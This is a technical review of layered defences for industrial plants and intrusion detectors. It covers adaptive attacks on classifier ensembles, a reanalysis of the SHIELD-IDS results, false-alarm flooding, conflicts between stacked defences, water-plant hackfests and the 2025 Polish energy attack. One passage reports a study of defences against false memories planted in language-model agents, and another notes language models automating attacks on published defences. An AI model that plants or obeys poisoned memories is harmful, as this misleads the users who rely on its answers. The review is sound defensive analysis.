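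By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues re-examined 13 recent defences and got past all of them. Athena wasn't among the 13, but three of them combined several classifiers, and those three were all tested on CIFAR-10.

| How the classifiers differ | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
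|---|---|---|
| Each sorts the classes into two groups in its own way | 57% | 5% |
| Training rewards them for differing in their predictions | 48% | 0% |
| Each stores its numbers with a different precision | 13.5% | 1.5%, with changes a third as large |

The second case needed almost no new ideas. The original test had stopped its search after ten steps. Larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, more steps cut it to 10%, and repeated attempts cut it to 7%. A different search method succeeded on the remaining images.

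Complicated defences often depended mostly on one part. One system combined four scores for each class, and its designers had attacked all four at once without success. But only one score mattered much, and an attack on that score, adjusted to get past a final check, reduced accuracy to 1%. The designers of another system tried to fool every detector, although only one detector judged any given input. An attack on a whole stack therefore has to target its final decision, which may mean ignoring most of its parts.

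The 2020 study also explains why attacks built on one model and then used against another are poor evidence. They typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim that a defence withstands up to about half of all attacks.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

A newer image defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines judgements from several layers of one network that processes each image at several resolutions. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under a standard set of attacks, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced it to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The rule for combining the judgements had made it hard for the standard attacks to find effective changes to an image. The team searched for changes using a version that averaged the judgements, and these also worked against the real defence.

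The attackers' first version had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the agreed limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found it. The corrected paper still reports a severe loss of accuracy.

The theoretical case for diversity is sound, but only for attacks designed against a single model. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if such an attack fools the members of a voting ensemble independently, the chance that it fools the majority falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. A similar result holds when the members' failures are weakly correlated. An attacker who targets the vote itself, however, searches for inputs on which the members fail together.

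Diversity is also hard to maintain. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that a common way of making each network more robust, limiting how sharply its output can change, also made the networks more alike. Attacks on one then worked more often on the others, which weakened the ensemble. The paper's training method, which keeps the networks different, reduced this transfer.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many distinct attacks it takes to fool a given share of a group of models. On MNIST, groups with varied designs and training needed more attacks than groups of near-copies. When 20 varied classifiers all learned from the same teacher model, fewer attacks were enough. Each classifier alone was about as hard to fool as before, so testing them one at a time would have missed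 the change. The measure suits a region where many plants each run one of the models, but to defeat a single plant's stack, an attacker needs one input that gets past enough layers at once.

Adversarial training remains the main exception to the pattern of broken defences. *CARE* (2024), which used security data instead of photographs, found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble, but that an ensemble with adversarial training and carefully chosen weights resisted several attacks, including adaptive ones. The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. He and colleagues themselves advised choosing defences that cover each other's weaknesses, and diversity does seem to make attacks harder, but none of these studies shows that diversity is enough against someone who attacks the combination.

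Requiring more effort from attackers may not protect a plant for long, either. According to the 2020 study, nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could break published image defences without human help. It described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

### SHIELD-IDS: three layers and a constant answer

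In June 2026, *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) proposed a stack of the kind that the image researchers had been breaking. The stack judges ordinary network traffic and uses no readings from a physical process. A screen first labels statistically unusual inputs as malicious. A smoother then replaces each value in the remaining inputs with the median of itself and its two neighbours, and six classifiers of different types vote. Zaman and Shahzad argue that an attacker must produce an input that "clears all three layers independently".

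The test can't support that claim because the team didn't design any attack to account for the screen, the smoother or the vote. They designed one set of manipulated inputs against the neural network and another against the random forest, two of the six classifiers, and then sent both sets through the stack. The paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

Even against these borrowed attacks, the results are poor. The stack raised accuracy from 72.0% for the undefended neural network to 84.5%. The paper reports this as a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but it is a gain of 12.5 points, or 17.4% in relative terms. An undefended support vector machine, one of the six classifiers, scored 86.5% on the same test.

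The 86.5% accuracy is suspicious because the support vector machine apparently gave the same answer for every input. If a share p of the samples belongs to the larger class, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of p. Its precision and F1, averaged over both classes in proportion to their size, are p² and 2p²/(1 + p). With p = 0.865, these are 0.7482 and 0.8024, which exactly match the published values for the support vector machine.

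The paper doesn't publish the underlying counts, but all seven rows of its results fit a test of 200 samples, with 173 in the larger class and 27 in the smaller.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Smaller class recognised, of 27 | Larger class mislabelled, of 173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, undefended | 72.0% | 11 | 40 |
| Random forest, undefended | 79.5% | 6 | 20 |
| Random forest with smoothing | 82.0% | 2 | 11 |
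| Six-way vote | 83.0% | 1 | 8 |
| Full stack | 84.5% | 0 | 4 |
| Logistic regression, undefended | 86.0% | 0 | 1 |
| Support vector machine, undefended | 86.5% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises down the table as the configurations lose their ability to tell the two classes apart. The full stack recognised none of the smaller class, and the paper doesn't say whether that class was the attacks or the harmless traffic. The stack would be no use to an operator in both cases, since it either missed all 27 attacks or missed four attacks and raised an alarm on every harmless sample.

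Averaging the share of correct answers in each class gives a fairer comparison, because always giving the same answer then scores 50%. On this measure, the undefended neural network scores 59% and the full stack 49%. The layers seem to have improved the headline figure by pushing answers towards the more common class.

On a second dataset, the stack scored 89.5%, while several undefended classifiers scored 94.0%. Zaman and Shahzad attribute the lower score to the screen, which flags some legitimate traffic, and argue that catching more attacks is worth the loss. They don't report how many more attacks it caught.

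### Intrusion detectors that faced an adaptive attacker

Other recent studies let the attacker respond to the defence, but few do so fully. Olukola and Rahimi attacked their multi-stage system with full knowledge of it, searching for inputs that kept its detection scores low. The attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and the system stayed 94.4% accurate. This is much better evidence than a borrowed attack gives, but they say it is not a formal guarantee. The system's overall accuracy of 85.0% also has a 95% confidence interval from 74.1% to 92.5%, about the width expected from 60 test cases. A complete test would also attack the shortcut the system uses when its classifiers agree.

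*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) also used attacks that adapt to the detector as they run. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test an attacker who targets the alarm threshold itself, and that such an attacker could plausibly do more damage.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) addresses the possibility that an attack fails only because the search was poor. It tests detectors built from decision trees with an exact search, which finds a successful change within the limits whenever one exists, on up to 200 traffic records for each kind of attack. This matters for SHIELD-IDS, which relies on decision trees because they give little guidance to searches that follow a model's gradients. An exact search doesn't need gradients. The study's neural detectors faced only approximate searches, so the paper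 warns that they may look more robust than they are.

As its title indicates, the same study distinguishes between detecting disguised versions of familiar attacks and detecting unfamiliar kinds of attack. These abilities are easy to confuse, but a detector may have only the first, so a stack needs separate tests for each.

*Baiting AI* (2026) studies a setting closer to a real plant. Its attacker is a program that trains against five detectors of industrial traffic in a sandbox and learns to do more harm without being detected. An attacker with such a sandbox can make all their failed attempts there, where no operator receives the alarms.

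### How far packets and physics restrain the attacker

Attackers can alter network traffic less freely than they can alter an image. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measurements that traffic detectors use into three groups. An outside attacker can directly change the first group, which covers how long a connection lasts and how many packets and bytes the attacker sends. The second group, totals and rates, changes as a result. The attacker cannot change the third group, which covers the packets and bytes the victim sends back, the protocol and the port numbers. The paper's attacks kept to these limits and still evaded detectors, without access to the real detector or its training data. A second detector, trained to recognise such traffic, caught most of it.

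*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviewed earlier tests and found that many ignored such limits or didn't explain how they enforced them. In one industrial study, Anthi and colleagues used a neural network to build attacks and sent them to tree-based detectors without checking that the altered values were still consistent with each other. Inconsistent inputs can distort a test in either direction. They may fool a classifier even though no real traffic could produce them, or a simple consistency check might catch them at once.

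Enforcing consistency is difficult. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* required eight relationships between measurements to hold, such as those linking totals to their parts, but couldn't guarantee that a real sequence of packets existed for every altered record. According to the paper, tighter limits could only make the detectors look more robust.

In a plant, balance equations restrict the attacker in a similar way. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, each compromised sensor gives the attacker one more value to adjust, and each independent conservation equation removes at most one degree of freedom. An intruder who controls five sensors linked by two independent balances still has at least three degrees of freedom. These equations therefore restrict an intruder with a few sensors much more than one who controls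 a whole site.

Using different types of learned detector adds less protection than one might hope. Ennaji and colleagues (2026) note that the attacks Erba and colleagues built without access to the detector worked against three kinds of neural network. All three were trained on data from the same process, so they tended to classify the same readings as normal.

Disguising an attack may also stop it from doing harm, as Kravchik and Shabtai found on SWaT. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) therefore compares the signals of original and disguised attacks on a car's internal network to judge whether the disguised attack would still affect the vehicle. It also checks whether an attacker could produce the messages fast enough, assuming they can be computed in advance. Few studies of whole stacks include either check.

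### How to test a stack

A useful test has a false alarm rate, a set of sensors the attacker controls and a limit on how much the attacker can change, all fixed at the start. The defender then freezes the design and gives the attacker all of it, including the thresholds, gates and the fallback's switching rule. The attacker designs the attack against the system's final decision.

Testing a defence with several attacks is better than testing it with one, provided the results are combined properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each input by the most successful attack on it. If two attacks each fool the stack on a different half of the inputs, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time.

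The attack needs testing too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used a check in which the tester modifies the defence so that every input is guaranteed to have a successful attack nearby. If the search for attacks misses it, the search is too weak. The original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed this check only 60% of the time. After a bug of their own, the team also wrote a separate program to verify that the final inputs stayed within the limits.

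To find out what each layer contributes, the tester removes one layer at a time and lets the attacker search for new attacks. Replaying the old attacks isn't enough, because the remaining layers may allow a more harmful one. The next table shows the results for a tank with the stricter chi-squared test, the cumulative-sum test and the float switch. The attacker controls the level reading and stays below the alarm thresholds.

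| Layers in place | Fastest hidden rise | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2 mm/s | Float switch closes the valve after 2,000 s |
| Without the chi-squared test | 0.2 mm/s | Float switch closes the valve after 2,000 s |
| Without the cumulative-sum test | 0.88 mm/s | Float switch closes the valve after 455 s |
| Without the float switch | 0.2 mm/s | The tank overflows after 2,500 s |

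Only the float switch prevents the overflow. If the switch failed, the cumulative-sum test would give the operators about 32 more minutes. The chi-squared test does nothing against this attacker and raises one false alarm a day. But removing one layer at a time can mislead the tester when two layers do the same job. If the tank had two float switches, removing either one would change nothing, and an engineer might conclude that the tank needed neither. The tester should also try each layer alone.

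The tester should measure each layer's conditional miss rate twice, first against an attacker who knows every other layer and then against one who knows them all. A layer that does well in the first test but badly in the second protects the plant only as long as the attacker doesn't know about it. Metzen's detector would show this pattern, because it stopped more than half of the attacks designed against Gong's detector but failed once the attacker's search included it.

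The results should include the physical outcome, in litres spilled or minutes gained, as well as the share of attacks detected. They should also include a trivial baseline, such as a range check, at the same false alarm rate, and a detector that always gives the same answer. A detector that never raises an alarm is right 87.9% of the time on SWaT's test data and 94.2% of the time on WADI's.

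## How one layer can weaken another

The tank's chi-squared test was useless against an attacker who knew the whole stack, but it did little harm. A new layer can do more harm than that by changing which attacks reach the next layer, giving attackers an alarm they can trigger, removing evidence that another layer needs, or using up the time left to respond.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

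Improving the first layer of a stack can change the second layer's conditional miss rate, even if nobody touches the second layer. Engineers who reuse the old rate can therefore miscalculate how often the whole stack fails. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested for this effect on a simulated car driven by a neural network. The safety monitor, a conventional program, used a separate laser scanner to measure the distance and speed of obstacles, and braked when a crash was imminent.

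The team saved the controller network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the same drives with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The replays showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

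| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Monitor's conditional miss rate | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes on its own but 18% more with the monitor. In normal traffic the increase was only 4%, which could be chance. A prediction based on the second version's miss rates would have given the fifth an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174. The car averaged 0.256 crashes per kilometre with the first version, so training still helped overall.

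The same thing can happen in a plant. Suppose a detector misses 100 of every 1,000 attacks, 80 of them fast and 20 slow. A second layer misses 10% of the fast attacks that reach it and 60% of the slow ones. Engineers then retrain the detector, with one of two results.

| Detector | Fast attacks let through | Slow attacks let through | Missed by both layers | Second layer's conditional miss rate |
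|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 20% |
| Better at both types | 20 | 15 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 31% |
| Better at fast, worse at slow | 10 | 35 | 1 + 21 = 22 | 49% |

Either way, the retrained detector lets through fewer than half as many attacks as before, and the second layer misses a larger share of the attacks that reach it because a larger share of them are slow. But the plant becomes less safe only if the detector gets worse at catching slow attacks. As long as the second layer's miss rate for each type of attack stays the same, more attacks can get past both layers only if some type gets past the first layer more often.

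By the same reasoning, the fifth version of the car's controller must have avoided many of the easy hazards and created more of the ones that the monitor handles badly. For instance, a controller that has learned to drive faster leaves a monitor less time to brake.

Without the monitor, the simulated car crashed every one to three kilometres, far more often than any real car. Terrosi and colleagues followed a single course of training, so they showed that the effect can occur but not how often it does. The test may also have overstated the monitor's benefit, because false alarms could not cause accidents in it. On a real road, braking suddenly for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision.

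They recommend testing the complete vehicle again after every change to the learned controller, which is how they found the effect in the simulation. With a real vehicle, this would take far more driving than testing each layer separately, because accidents in a mature vehicle are so rare. A plant that regularly retrains its detector has the same problem. An easier first check would be to count the detector's misses by type of attack, since a rise in any one type is a warning even when the overall miss rate has fallen.

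### Alarms as a target

*Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that makes harmless messages look like attacks, whereas most research on manipulated traffic concerns attacks disguised as harmless messages. The attacker controls one authorised device, such as a temperature sensor, and doesn't know how the detector works. The device sends valid messages with ordinary readings in an unusual but permitted format.

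The team collected about 83,000 such messages on a small test network and gave them to four published detectors. All four had correctly classified every unaltered message of this kind as harmless. One classified 80% of the altered messages as attacks, and the other three classified all of them that way. Requiring high confidence before raising an alarm would have helped only one detector, because the other three were more than 90% confident in over nine-tenths of their mistakes.

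The unaltered messages apparently came from a standard dataset rather than the team's own network, so the change of network may explain part of the result. The team also tested only unencrypted traffic.

To estimate the effect on operators, Ahsan and Liu simulated a team that spends 30 seconds on each alert and so can handle 120 an hour. The team receives 115 to 119 alerts an hour, of which 0.8% to 16% are the attacker's false alarms. The waiting time for genuine alerts rose from 56 to 154 seconds in a one-hour simulation, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours in a one-day simulation. The paper describes these figures both as averages and as cumulative totals, so it is unclear how long any one alert waited.

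A standard formula for queues gives a check. If alerts arrive at random and each takes a time s to handle, the average wait is

ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the number of alerts arriving per hour divided by the number the team can handle. With 117 alerts an hour, the average wait is just under 10 minutes, so the one-day figures may be minutes rather than hours. With 119 alerts, it is nearly 30 minutes. Two extra false alarms an hour therefore triple the wait, and from 120 alerts an hour the backlog grows without limit.

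A real attacker has no reason to stay below that limit. The simulation assumes 50,000 devices that each send one message a second. If the attacker controlled 1% of them and 80% of their messages raised alarms, operators would get about 400 false alarms a second unless software grouped them. The misclassification rates are therefore a better guide to the danger than the simulated delays.

The consequences are more direct when an alarm triggers a fallback automatically. Suppose every network alarm closes the tank's valve for ten minutes. The tank can supply its customers for nearly 17 minutes without being refilled, so one false alarm does no harm. If a second alarm closes the valve again just as it reopens, the customers run out of water. After that, one message that triggers an alarm every ten minutes keeps the tank empty. The attacker can do this without access to the valve, the level sensor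 or the controller, because the defence operates the valve.

This scenario is an inference, since Ahsan and Liu modelled people who investigate each alert, not an automatic response. As a precaution, the valve could close only if a residual test on the water level also raises an alarm. The altered messages carry ordinary readings, so they would not trigger that test. But this is an all-alarm rule, so an attacker who can evade the residual test would also prevent the automatic closure.

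The remedy that the team did test was adversarial training. They added altered messages, labelled as harmless, to the training data. All four retrained detectors then classified such messages correctly, but one detector's overall accuracy fell to about 52%. Two others became much worse at identifying some real attacks. The results for one of these two were:

| Type of attack | Correctly identified before | Correctly identified after |
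|---|---|---|
| Port scanning (looking for open services) | 51% | 0% |
| SQL injection (sending commands to a database) | 92% | 19% |
| Malicious uploads | 46% | 37% |
| Password attacks | 14% | 89% |

Most of the attacks that the detector no longer identified would still raise an alarm, because it mistook them for other attacks. It labelled the port scans as floods and about 73% of the SQL injections as password attacks. Before retraining, it had labelled most password attacks as SQL injections, so retraining may partly have reversed an existing confusion. The wrong label could be harmful if the plant chooses its fallback by type of attack.

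After retraining, the fourth detector kept its accuracy on real attacks. But when the team varied the topic names in the altered messages, the detector recognised only 35% of those messages as harmless. Retraining therefore did not reliably protect any of the four detectors without also harming it.

### Defences that undo each other

A later defence can also remove an earlier one. For example, the owner of a learned model can train it to respond to a secret pattern. This response serves as a watermark that proves ownership if someone steals the model. Adversarial training suppresses such hidden patterns, so an owner who adds it to resist manipulated inputs may lose the watermark.

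In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) proposed a rule that predicts conflicts between two defences without any training runs. The prediction depends on the order in which engineers apply the defences and on whether each acts before, during or after training.

Two defences applied at the same stage conflict when the second changes the whole model or all the training data, because it overwrites what the first did. They are compatible when the second changes only individual records or nothing at all. Defences applied at different stages conflict only when the first depends on a weakness that the second reduces. For example, a watermark that works like a backdoor depends on the model being vulnerable to backdoors, so a later defence that reduces this vulnerability also weakens the watermark.

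Under an older rule of thumb, two defences are compatible only if they act at different stages. Duddu and colleagues compared this rule with their own on 30 pairs of defences that nobody had tested together. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, so a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Their rule scored 86% and the older one 36%. On eight pairs from earlier studies, the scores were 90% and 40%, but the team had used earlier studies to refine its rule, so the 30 new pairs are the fairer test.

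In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software that tests combinations of defences by running them instead of predicting the results. They prepared 11 image-classifier defences, which can form more than 700 combinations. The results agreed with earlier work on 13 pairs and disagreed on three. In one of these, the rule from 2024 had predicted that adversarial training would be compatible with a method for explaining a model's decisions, but the explanations became less accurate. The two teams used different explanation methods and images, so the disagreement doesn't show that either team is wrong.

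The stage at which a defence acts made a large difference. Adversarial training and the removal of unusual records from the training data both scored better when combined. Removing backdoors from the finished model conflicted with adversarial training, although both kinds of cleaning protect against manipulated training data. Layers with the same purpose could also reinforce each other. A model with one defence against manipulated inputs applied during training and another applied afterwards resisted those inputs better than a model with only one.

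The order of the defences also mattered, sometimes only when a third defence was present. When engineers watermarked the training data and removed unusual records from it, the order made no difference. When they also used adversarial training, the watermark survived much better if they had removed the unusual records first. Testing only the first two defences would have missed this. Duddu and colleagues' rule could miss such effects too, because it checks combinations of three or more defences in pairs.

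Sharma and colleagues report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. They count improvements as well as losses as interference. They also count any change above 2%, but elsewhere accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs, so some of the smaller effects may be noise.

An engineer can use the rule as a quick first check, but running the complete combination is the stronger test. Both teams worked only with image classifiers, so neither approach has been shown to work on a plant's sensor readings.

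### Purification ahead of a residual test

In a plant, the conflict between purification and a physical residual test may be more worrying. Purification makes readings look more normal, so it could hide the abnormal readings that the residual test looks for. The autoencoder tested on the Tennessee Eastman process removed useful detail, but that experiment used a learned classifier, so the effect on a residual test is an inference.

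Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the tank's level and flow readings together before the cumulative-sum test checks them. In its training data, the level always rose when more water came in than went out, so its output tends to satisfy the water balance even when its input does not.

An attacker now freezes the reported level while the true level rises by 0.8 mm per second. With the raw flow readings, the residual is 0.8 mm each second, which would soon set off the alarm. But the autoencoder may lower the inflow reading to better match the frozen level, until it implies a rise of only 0.2 mm per second. The residual then equals the test's allowance of 0.2 mm, so the alarm never sounds. The tank overflows after 625 seconds, compared with about 2,500 seconds for the slow attack that evades the same test on raw readings.

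The better the autoencoder has learned the water balance, the less evidence of the attack it leaves for the residual test. The 2024 rule would still approve this pair, because it checks whether a later defence undoes an earlier one, and the residual test comes second and changes nothing. The rule does not check whether an earlier defence removes evidence that a later one needs, as the autoencoder does here.

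The simplest remedy is to send the raw readings to the residual test and the purified ones only to the learned detector. The residual test needs purification less because it does not rely on learned patterns that small changes can exploit. If either detector can raise the alarm, the plant also gets extra false alarms. Both the conflict and this remedy follow from the tank example, not from an experiment.

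### Delays and false rejections

When layers work in sequence, their delays add up. In the tank, a 60-second delay meant that the fallback had to take over at 914 mm, and each further second lowers that level by 1 mm. Suppose engineers add a purification model that waits for 30 seconds of readings and a second detector that takes another 60 seconds to check the first one's alarms. The fallback must then take over at 824 mm. Delays that seem acceptable individually together bring the switching level closer to normal operation, where ordinary fluctuations are more likely to trigger the fallback. Running the two detectors in parallel would save up to 60 seconds but require more computing.

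False rejections can add up too, as false alarms do under an any-alarm rule.

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) found a more complicated pattern in language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks. The agents studied store facts from a conversation and retrieve them later to answer questions, so an attacker could plant a false memory. Bhowmik measured the drawbacks of four defences against this when nobody was attacking, running each set-up three times on five long conversations and 255 questions.

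Two of the defences, a search for suspicious phrases and a check on each message's origin, never rejected anything. The origin check could not have, because the data did not record where messages came from. The third defence used a language model to screen each message before the agent stored anything from it, and blocked 0.4% of messages. The fourth used the model to judge each memory when the agent retrieved it, and rejected 2.2% of memories.

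| Defence | Extra text processed | Messages blocked | Retrieved memories rejected | Questions that lost a memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening messages | 1.5% | 0.4% | – | – |
| Judging memories | 3.0% | – | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the defences' drawbacks, only the extra processing added up when they were combined. The full stack rejected a smaller share of memories than the fourth defence alone, but the two set-ups had stored different memories, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. None of the defences detectably reduced the accuracy of the answers, although the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Bhowmik did not report delays because the model provider's limits would have distorted the measurements.

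The fourth defence shows how a low rejection rate can affect many decisions. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question. If each memory had an independent 2.2% chance of rejection, about 20% of questions would lose at least one. The actual share was 14.9%, because some questions lost several. In a sample of 50 rejections, 48 were not justified by the memory's content, and 26 removed something relevant to the question. Only three of those 26 turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the mistakes. Similarly, a gate that checks every reading in a plant could discard many good ones before anyone noticed a change in the detector's overall score.

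An earlier version of the study reported that the fourth defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. But the agent with that defence also used a different language model from the undefended agent. Bhowmik measured the effect of changing the model alone and found that it accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. As in the test of the simulated car, a change in one part of the system had distorted the measured effect of another.

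Bhowmik suggests reducing the false rejections by giving the fourth defence the question and the original message, so that it no longer evaluates a short memory out of context. The study did not test this, and the extra text would require more processing.

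## What live exercises and real plant attacks show

Most of the results so far come from recordings and simulations. Exercises in which invited teams attack a working plant, and investigations of attacks on real plants, are closer to what a plant owner faces.

### Invited teams against a working water plant

iTrust, the centre that runs the SWaT testbed, held exercises of this kind in 2016 and 2017. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, report how their own detector performed. Six teams from companies and universities attacked the plant in the first year and five in the second. They received details of its network and equipment a month in advance, as well as public descriptions of the defences, and scored more points for getting past more of them. They were therefore stronger than static attackers, but they did not have the complete knowledge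 that a full adaptive test requires.

The detector, Water Defense, checks rules derived from the plant's design, such as "if the inlet valve is open, water must be flowing". It also checks a water balance for each tank. Its rules run inside the controllers. In 2016 it detected 10 of 18 attacks. The next year, Adepu and Mathur added more rules and ran a second copy of the rules on data from the historian, the server that stores the plant's readings.

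The teams could attack as outside intruders, who were not allowed to touch the equipment, or as insiders, who were. Adepu and Mathur's lists of the 2017 attacks give these counts:

| Attacker | Attacks | Detected in the controllers | Detected at the historian | Detected by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | 17 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Insider | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 24 | 24 |

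In one attack, an insider tried to drain a tank from 820 to 420 mm without raising an alarm, and both copies detected it. The three attacks that only the second copy detected had falsified historian data, which the controllers don't receive.

Adepu and Mathur recommend running both copies where possible, but in this exercise the first copy detected nothing that the second missed. The better reason to keep the first copy is that an intruder who falsifies the historian's data could deceive the second while the first still receives the controllers' own readings. No attack in 2017 had that result.

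In four of the seven shared misses, insiders tampered with the wiring that carries sensor signals to the controllers. When a signal stops, the controller keeps using the last value it received and sends that value to the historian. Both copies therefore checked readings that were out of date but consistent with each other. These attacks lasted only seconds, and Adepu and Mathur expect that longer ones would probably have set off the alarm.

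A detector with its own connection to the sensors might have detected the difference. SWaT had one in 2016, running alongside a traffic monitor, three commercial products and Water Defense. The paper gives results only for Water Defense, so it can't show how often all six defences failed together.

The exercises show how much a detector's score can depend on who designs the attacks. In Adepu and Mathur's own earlier tests, Water Defense detected 33 of 37 attacks, or 89%. Against the invited teams, it detected 31 of 49, or 63%. Part of the drop comes from attacks that a process detector can't be expected to notice, such as one that blanked the operators' screens. Excluding the six 2016 attacks that did not disturb the process and the three 2017 attacks on the historian, the rate is 31 of 40, or 78%. Some of the remaining misses exposed gaps in the rules. In 2016, for example, no rule covered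 the water's chemistry, so Water Defense missed an attack on a dosing pump.

The judges recorded only attacks that achieved their aim, so the exercises give no false alarm rate. Adepu and Mathur have since seen no false alarms in normal operation, but they don't count alarms set off by a sticking valve, which operators would still have to investigate. The defence teams only raised alarms, so the exercises did not test what should happen after an alarm, and the paper leaves that question open.

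### One morning in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers set out to destroy equipment and data at Polish energy companies. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a smaller heat plant that serves about 50,000 people. Both heat plants also generate electricity.

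| Site | Main effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Grid operators lost contact with the farms | Generation did not depend on the damaged equipment |
| Large heat plant | Damage to data on server disks | Decoy files stopped the attack on more than 100 computers |
| Smaller heat plant | A turbine and a water-treatment system stopped | Operators restored the controllers from backups |

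At each farm, one device served as both the firewall and the remote-access gateway, and it often separated the internal networks from each other too. Its login page was open to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. An intruder with administrator rights on this device had passed all the barriers that a network diagram would have shown as separate. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, which may explain how the attackers could hit so many farms on the same day.

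Behind the gateway, many devices still had their factory passwords. Some controllers could check whether new software was genuine, but nobody had switched the check on, and a flaw would have let an intruder bypass it anyway. However, where an operator's computer had a different password, the attackers failed to crack the password and the computer survived.

The farms kept generating power because the damaged equipment was used to monitor and control them remotely, not because an alarm limited the harm. According to CERT Polska, the attackers also had enough access to threaten generation, but the grid could have coped with losing all 30 farms at once.

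**The large heat plant.** Intruders had been in this plant's network, at least intermittently, since the spring. Software that monitors each computer's behaviour flagged a probable theft of passwords, but this early alarm did not end the intrusion, and in July an intruder copied the organisation's entire account database. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind the spring and December activity.

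In December the attackers distributed a program that overwrites files. The antivirus software did not recognise it, but the monitoring software stopped it using decoy files, which trigger an alarm when something starts to change them. A modified version failed later the same day. The antivirus software and the decoys had different weaknesses, since a new program can escape recognition but still has to alter files to do damage. The attackers still overwrote parts of a server's disks after starting the machine from a separate operating system, where the monitoring software was presumably not running.

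The attackers reached the smaller heat plant from one of the wind farms, not through the plant's own firewall. They used a private mobile network through which the grid operator communicated with equipment at many sites. To keep intruders out of its own systems, the operator required its messages to the farm's controller to travel over a simple serial link, and the farm complied. But the router that carried those messages also had an administration page on the farm's ordinary network, which the requirements did not cover. The private network was meant to be safer than the internet, but it let any connected device contact any other, including those of other customers. The attackers used it to find a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password.

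The attackers explored the plant's network for about a week. Logs show that they scanned it on a Sunday, eight days before the attack. Traffic detectors are good at finding this kind of activity, but CERT Polska mentions no alarm. On 29 December the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water.

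The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers never lost heat. Recovery began at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the controllers again. Abbas and colleagues excluded this possibility from their recovery tests by assuming that the attacker stops interfering once the alarm sounds.

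Resetting the controllers during recovery also erased their logs. Maintenance was under way at the time, so the company first blamed a contractor and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of other attacks that day. The investigation then took more than three months, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

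### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

In some older attacks, too, a single cause made several layers fail. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings while it drove Iranian centrifuges outside their safe range. The false readings misled both the operators and the automatic protection that relied on the same controller.

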